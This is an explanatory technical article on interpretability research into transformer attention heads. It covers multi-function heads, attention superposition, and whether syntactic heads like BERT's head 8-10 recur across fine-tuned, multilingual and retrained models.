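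The original dispute affects the combined heads' 48% more than the individual heads' zeros. Makelov and colleagues were concerned that a learned direction can join activity that tracks name position, but which the next set of weights discards, to a normally inactive pathway. The swap would then change the answer by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. To test for this, they removed the discarded part of the direction and checked whether the effect survived. Wu and colleagues applied the test to Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, using the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered obviously genuine. Only 20% of the effect survived, so the test can reject a correct explanation. Even if the concern is valid, an unnatural route could inflate the combined heads' success but would not explain why each individual head failed.

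### A count built by several heads

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a much more detailed account of a mechanism that needs several heads. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to estimate how many characters remain on the line, although its input consists of tokens and doesn't include their lengths.

Several heads in one layer compare the number of characters used so far with the line width, and each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. A second head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters, and a third's between 5 and 15, so the sum of the three outputs distinguishes distances that the first head's output does not. When the researchers removed the part of the model's internal vector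 that holds the estimate of characters remaining, predictions got worse mainly where the next token was a line break.

The model counts the characters so far in a similar way. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

These heads fall between the complementary and jointly encoded cases, since each carries some information about the count but leaves some values ambiguous. The task doesn't involve grammar, but it shows that a trained language model can compute a precise quantity by combining the outputs of imprecise heads.

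Measurements of synergy across whole models are harder to interpret. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks heads in Gemma 3 4B and other models by the synergy and redundancy of every pair. Riedl and Rosas report that ablating the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks disproportionately. But the method records only the size of each head's output at each token, and it measures how the heads' activity develops over time, not what that activity reveals about a parse. It also uses the definition of redundancy that can make two unrelated pieces of information look like synergy.

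*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) found the opposite in early layers. Every group of three heads it tested, in GPT-2, BERT and a third model, was redundant. The two studies used different measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. Neither measured information about grammar.

### Heads with several jobs

Anthropic's HeadVis is a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, used it on an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had identified as measuring line width. They found three unrelated behaviours:

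- From a line break, the head attends to a previous line break, which helps to measure the line.
- The model's tokeniser splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- The tokeniser also splits long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which makes it less likely that they are all the same behaviour. A more direct test would build three heads that each perform one of the behaviours and check whether together they reproduce the original head. Luger and colleagues leave this for future work.

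The usual scoring method would miss all three of the head's functions. Dependency trees contain no line breaks, and converting tokens to words merges "interpret" with "ability" and "1" with "776". Attention between the merged pieces then counts as the word's attention to itself, which the argmax method ignores. The head's score would depend entirely on the rest of its attention.

A head can also have a single function that is broader than the task it was first noticed for. Earlier work had described another head in the same model as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever the model is about to repeat, such as an answer, a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one function, but they are not fully convinced.

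To estimate how common multi-function heads are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal values as the sum of a few "features" from a large learned set, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. Kissane and colleagues trained one on the combined head outputs of each layer. Each feature *i* is a direction with one slice $d_{i,k}$ for each head *k*, so they could calculate the head's share of it:

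$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

For each head, they then examined the ten features in which it had the largest share. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. The other 130, just over 90% of the total, appeared to do at least two tasks. They confirmed one case without the autoencoder by ablating heads in layer 10. Ablating head 10.2 did more damage than ablating any other head in that layer on two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses.

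The 90% figure is a rough estimate that relies on people's judgement of which features are related. It may be too low, because ten features may not be enough to reveal every job. It could also be too high, because an autoencoder can divide one job into many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features for copying particular tokens, and these features could all belong to a single copying function.

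There is some evidence of multi-function heads for linguistic relations too. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) confirms that heads appear to have specific functions, but finds that some heads in EuroLLM, Gemma and Qwen models attended to, or improved translation through, different relations in different language pairs.

### Attention superposition

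In attention superposition, a model spreads one attention function over several heads, and each of those heads takes part in several functions. This would let the model have more functions than heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an earlier two-head example from Anthropic. One head predicts the token that would be correct if a particular token had appeared earlier in the text. The other head cancels this prediction if that token did not appear. Anyone who studied only the first head would think it often made mistakes.

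A head can perform several functions without superposition. Luger and colleagues point out that its output has many dimensions, so it can write the result of each function in a separate direction. Later layers can then distinguish the results without using another head's output.

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for superposition in a real language model. They trained a replacement with 100,000 features for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each feature moved information between tokens using its own weighted mix of the layer's attention tables. They also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. That version usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

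Jermyn and colleagues called this a "moderate update" towards superposition. The less restricted version would probably have done better anyway, because it can use a single head whenever that works best. The evidence is therefore the size of the gap. They also found signs that functions extend across layers. An autoencoder trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two trained on those layers separately. They asked readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

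He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, used another kind of replacement, with thousands of small units per layer. For each unit in Pythia-160M, they counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of the unit's output. About half of the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (The main text gives the share spread over several heads as about 25%, but the appendix, which reports the counts, implies about 50%.)

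A unit spread over two heads doesn't necessarily hold information that both heads lack. One unit predicts "you" when "you" has followed the preceding words before, and its output comes almost equally from two heads. Each head does this kind of copying by itself, so the split could just be redundancy.

A clearer case would be a function that makes no sense in any single head but becomes recognisable when several are viewed together. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They exclude the line-breaking heads because each is interpretable by itself. The evidence for superposition is therefore mostly statistical, and none of it concerns a labelled grammatical relation.

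*Progress on Attention* also did not explain why heads attend where they do. Treebank scores measure where heads attend, and the paper's replacement layer took this information from the original model's attention tables. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread proposes breaking each attention score into interactions between features at the two tokens. Luger and colleagues used this method in HeadVis.

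### What several jobs do to a score

Suppose pronouns make up a tenth of all objects, and a head finds the right verb for 95% of them. For other objects it does something unrelated and picks the right verb only 5% of the time. Its overall score on objects is 14%, too low for a table of best heads, even though it is highly accurate on pronouns. Scoring the relation separately by word type, distance or kind of text would reveal such a head. But each extra category adds chances for some head to score well by luck, so the result would need to be confirmed on new sentences.

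A high score can also mislead, because it may describe only part of what a head does. Head 8-10 finds most direct objects in newspaper text, but its score doesn't show what it does with a recipe or a table of figures, or how much of its behaviour involves objects. Luger and colleagues found that a head's behaviour over a broad range of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Averages over a dataset can hide differences between heads. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found heads in a small transformer that seemed to do the same thing on average, giving the correct token about 0.8 of their attention. On individual sequences, their attention could be quite different, and their effects weren't additive. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence of superposition.

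Finding jointly encoded information would require testing combinations of heads. BERT-base has 10,296 pairs of heads, so even a search limited to pairs would need strict controls for chance findings. There is less reason to expect much undiscovered joint information about dependency trees, since a simple weighted sum of BERT's heads already recovers much of the parse.

### Reasons to keep scoring heads

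A head is a real part of the model, with its own query and key matrices and its own softmax, whereas the features of a sparse autoencoder depend on how researchers trained it. The autoencoders also lose information. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the real outputs in GPT-2 small with the autoencoders' reconstructions, they recovered between 76% and 99% of each layer's contribution to prediction.

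A result from He, Wang and colleagues suggests that heads are a sensible scale for studying where a model attends. Their replacement layer worked much worse if it had fewer independent pairs of query and key matrices than the original had heads, or if those matrices were narrower than the originals. They could divide the heads' output into thousands of small pieces, but they could not simplify to the same degree the computation that determines where heads attend. Head scores depend only on where heads attend.

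Heads in the same layer also differ from one another, which analysing whole layers would hide. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B and found that most layers contain at least one pair with almost unrelated outputs.

Researchers can read attention weights directly, without training anything, but the weight between two words may depend on information copied there from other words. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto the "a", and the later head was comparing the two countries. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

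Some heads do have one main function. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists several known types, including induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, an induction head helps predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. On the measure from He, Wang and colleagues, one head in Pythia-160M contributes 4.00 to this behaviour, and the next most important contributes 0.89.

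Studying individual heads can also show that apparent duplicates differ. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 gives the expected word about 0.7 of its attention when only one preceding word matches. Head 5.1 gives it less than 0.3 until at least two words match, and then more than 0.7. When the researchers edited longer matches in real text so that only one word still matched, head 5.1's average attention to the expected word fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. They had suspected the difference from autoencoder features, but could confirm it from the attention weights alone.

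## Whether the same head appears again in another model

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 belong to the one set of weights that OpenAI released as GPT-2 small. If someone trained the same design again from different random weights, the new head 5.5 would probably do something else, and the same goes for BERT's head 8-10. A best-head result might still generalise, but it could do so in three different senses:

- The head with the same number does the same job in the other model.
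- Some head does that job, whatever its number.
- The scores of all the heads have a similar distribution.

### Why head numbers are arbitrary

A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads doesn't affect what the model computes. Swapping heads 3 and 10, along with all their matrices, only changes the order of the terms in the sum. A 12-head layer therefore has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orderings. The initial random weights follow the same distribution for every head, so no head number is more likely than another to end up with a given function. If two separately trained BERTs each had exactly one object head in layer 8, there would be a 1 in 12 chance that the two heads had the same number.

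A head's layer number means more than its number within the layer, because layer 8 works on what layer 7 has produced. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats a head's function and its position as separate questions. He also asks when in training the head appears, how it interacts with other components, and which region of the space of possible weights it occupies.

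### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Fine-tuning starts from a model's trained weights, so head 8-10 of the fine-tuned model starts as a copy of head 8-10 of the original, and it makes sense to compare heads by number.

Huber and Carenini scored the heads of four fine-tuned BERTs (three for sentiment, one for textual inference) and three fine-tuned BARTs (two for summarisation, one for question answering). Heads that matched discourse trees closely before fine-tuning generally still did afterwards, although the best head changed. Huber and Carenini took this to mean that the discourse information is general and needs only small adjustments for each task.

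Huber and Carenini also compared the trees from each model's ten best heads across models, excluding heads that made the top ten in only one model. Trees from the same head in two models were more alike than trees from different heads, and the difference was significant at the 5% level in a two-sided t-test. The exception was one dependency head whose trees matched poorly across models, which they suggest encodes something specific to the fine-tuning task.

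The conclusion is plausible, but probably less certain than the test suggests. A t-test assumes independent observations, but each head contributes to many of the pairs. Dropping heads that appeared in only one top ten also removes some of those that fine-tuning changed most. Shuffling the head labels many times and repeating the comparison would address the first problem but not the second.

Fine-tuning hardly changes the distribution of scores, except at the top. For BERT's dependency trees on RST-DT, fine-tuning on any of the four tasks changes the mean over heads by at most 0.6 points and the median by at most 0.9, but lowers the maximum by 2.4 to 3.5. For BART on GUM, the best head in the original model scores 0.1 points above the chain baseline. The best head scores 1.1 points above the baseline after fine-tuning on one summarisation dataset and 1.8 points below it after fine-tuning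 on the other.

Training that rewards syntax directly can change which head is best. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual BERT on dependency parsing in 18 languages, and afterwards a different head gave the best whole trees in 14 of them. The best head also depended on which weights they trained, even with the same starting weights and training sentences. Head 11-10 was best in 11 languages when they trained all the weights, while head 12-5 was best in 15 when they trained only the matrices that produce the value vectors.

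### One model in 18 languages

Before that extra training, Ravishankar and colleagues tested whether the same heads of multilingual BERT track the same relations in different languages. They used 1,000 sentences professionally translated into each language, so the content was the same throughout. Their best example is head 3-9, the subject head mentioned earlier, which works in both English and Hindi. The best heads for objects varied much more from language to language.

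| Relation | Mean accuracy of the best head (%) | Standard deviation across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 88 | 6 |
| Adjectival modifier | 85 | 12 |
| Object | 64 | 13 |
| Subject | 58 | 16 |

For whole trees, seven heads score highest in at least one language. Head 10-8 is best in seven languages (Czech, German, English, Finnish, Polish, Russian and Swedish), where it beats the baseline of linking neighbouring words by 6 to 13 points. Head 2-3 is best in French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, but it beats the baseline by only one or two points. It may simply be linking neighbouring words. If so, its recurrence is much less interesting than head 10-8's.

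The overall pattern of scores recurs more reliably than the best head does. Accuracy rises and falls across the layers in almost the same way in every language, and nearly all the heads in layer 7 do well.

All 18 languages share one set of weights, so the result shows only that this model reuses heads across languages. A second multilingual BERT might use different heads, or share fewer of them across languages.

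### Summarisers and small models trained again from scratch

Xiao and colleagues trained their 48-head summariser five times on the same news articles, from different initial weights. In every run, one head held most of the discourse information. It was often in the second layer, but its position varied. This supports the claim that some head will come to hold most of this information, but it is evidence against expecting that head at the same position in each model. The runs may not be fully independent, since each summariser uses a pre-trained BERT to encode the discourse units.

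Xiao and colleagues show the individual heads only on heat maps, so the spread of the best score across runs is hard to judge. For the averaged tables in the second layer, they report 18.2 UAS on RST-DT and 13.2 on GUM, with a standard deviation across runs of 3.3 points on both. Huber and Carenini's comparison of BERT with BART used one training run of each, and the best dependency heads differ by about 3.5 points. If best-head scores vary as much between runs as these averages do, retraining either model could close that gap.

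Trott studied a much simpler pattern, attention to the previous token, in Pythia, a family of English models whose developers released several training runs. He used nine runs at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For every head, he averaged the attention weight from each token to the one before it, then followed the highest-scoring head through training.

The maximum rose at nearly the same point in all 36 models, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to all of them explained 95% of the variation. The head's position was less consistent, and in the smallest model it appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A maximum can therefore be highly reproducible even when different heads achieve it. Trott notes that he measured only where these heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

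### How closely retrained heads match

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of head stability, training GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these had 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and used one of two training procedures. Each was trained 50 times on 2 billion tokens. The other two used the GPT-2 small design, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and were each trained five times on 9 billion tokens.

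To compare heads without relying on their numbers, Bali and colleagues ran every model on 100 prompts and looked for each head's closest counterpart in the same layer of every other run:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \overline{\cos}\big(A_h^{m},A_j^{n}\big)$$

Here $A_h^{m}$ is the attention table of head *h* in run *m*, *j* ranges over the heads in the same layer of run *n*, and *N* is the number of runs. The cosine measures how similar two tables are, and the bar denotes its average over the prompts. A head with an identical counterpart in every other run scores 1.

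Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability score was close to 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers grew with depth. Middle-layer heads were also the least like the other heads in their own layer. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly. Most heads still matched best with a head in the same layer, but middle-layer heads often matched best with one in a neighbouring layer.

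Eight of the nine BERT heads in Clark and colleagues' table of best heads are in layers 6 to 9 of 12, inside that range. BERT's syntactic heads are therefore in the part of the network where replication matters most. BERT was not among the models tested, so the location of these heads does not show that they are unstable.

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret because Bali and colleagues don't report how well untrained heads match. The measure takes the best of 8, 12 or 16 candidates, so even unrelated heads would score above their average similarity. Having more candidates may also explain why the gap between layers was somewhat smaller with 16 heads per layer than with 8.

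Stability also depends on prompt length. It fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself. The first token in a GPT-style model can attend only to itself, so every pair of heads agrees on that row of the attention matrix. Two heads that put each token's attention entirely on one token, and agreed only on the first row, would score 0.20 on a 5-token prompt but 0.02 on a 50-token prompt.

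The measure also covers the whole attention table, so two heads that both link objects to their verbs but differ on every other word would get a low stability score despite having equal scores on the treebank.

Switching from the optimiser Adam to AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step, made heads substantially more stable in the deeper models and barely affected how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore build models that predict text equally well but whose heads are not equally reproducible.

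When Bali and colleagues deleted heads one at a time, they found that in the later layers, the heads that were less stable between runs tended to matter more, although the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, was more similar between runs than the heads were. They measured its similarity in a different way, one that ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale. Still, the result fits the possibility that separately trained models reach similar internal states through different heads.

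### Word-sense heads in nine small models

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model distinguish the senses of a word such as "lamb", which is meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They scored each head by how much attention it directs from the ambiguous noun to the word before it, which determines the noun's meaning. They scored the whole model by how well the distances between its vectors for the noun predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are.

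In the main release of Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads, head 3-2 gave the deciding word 0.76 of its attention on average, 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for all heads. Its attention to that word rose at about the same point in training as the model's ability to separate word senses. Disabling heads 3-1 and 3-2 harmed that ability more than disabling two other heads in the layer. Head 3-1 mattered more early in this training run, and head 3-2 mattered more later.

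Rivière and Trott then repeated the search in nine other training runs of the same model. In every run, attention to the deciding word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Rivière and Trott conclude that different mechanisms may support the same ability, even in models with the same design and training data.

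The head that recurs across the nine runs may simply be a previous-token head, not a word-sense head. The deciding word always comes immediately before the noun, so any previous-token head would score well. Trott's previous-token heads in Pythia-14M were also in layer 3 or layer 4. In the main model, changing the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb" moved most of head 3-2's attention to "of", while head 3-1 continued to attend to "friendly". The replication covered only the original search, not this test, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds of head.

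In the larger Pythia-410M, most of the candidate heads were in layers 1 to 4 of 24, with a few in the last three, whereas the smaller model's were halfway through its six layers. Some of the larger model's heads still attended to the deciding word when it was further away or a different part of speech, which none of the smaller model's heads did in general. Yet disabling the six most consistent heads had a tiny effect, and no effect in the layer that best separated word senses. A bigger model of the same family can therefore have heads that work across more sentences but depend less on each one. Rivière and Trott suggest that the 384 heads may overlap in function.

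### Reporting one model or many

The result that head 8-10 finds 86.8% of direct objects applies to one set of weights. It is useful to anyone who studies or edits that released model, and supporting it requires no retraining. A single model is only one sample, however, for the broader claim that training on hidden words produces a head that finds objects. Testing more sentences, even with held-out selection, makes the estimate for that model more precise but doesn't show whether another model trained the same way would have such a head.

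The number of runs limits how general the claim can be. If a pattern appears in all *n* runs, the 95% lower bound on the share of runs that would show it is $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 55% for five runs, 72% for nine and 94% for 50. Xiao and colleagues' five summarisers are thus compatible with more than four in ten runs having no standout head.

A study of several runs should search for the best head again in each one and report how the scores vary. Head 8-10 in a retrained BERT would probably have a different function, so checking only that head would wrongly suggest that the result had failed to replicate. A claim about the distribution of scores would need the minimum, median, mean and maximum for every run. A run with lower scores wouldn't necessarily be worse at grammar, given Chen and colleagues' comparison of BERT seeds.

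In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERTs from scratch on datasets of different sizes, with five runs for each size. They plotted the average unlabeled attachment score (UAS) of the best heads, with a band showing the variation between runs. The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, so a claim that a training method produces syntactic heads must also specify the amount of data.

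In a mathematical analysis of a simplified attention model with little data and weak regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the heads differed from one another only because they fitted chance patterns in the training sample. Distinct attention patterns in one trained model therefore do not by themselves show that the heads have learned distinct features of the data.

Developers train most large models only once, and Trott accepts that this makes generalisation hard to study. This is less of a problem for BERT. Bali and colleagues cite earlier work that used five retrained copies, and scoring their heads requires no further training. Recomputing Clark and colleagues' table for those copies would show whether an object head as accurate as 8-10 is typical of BERT or a chance result of one run.
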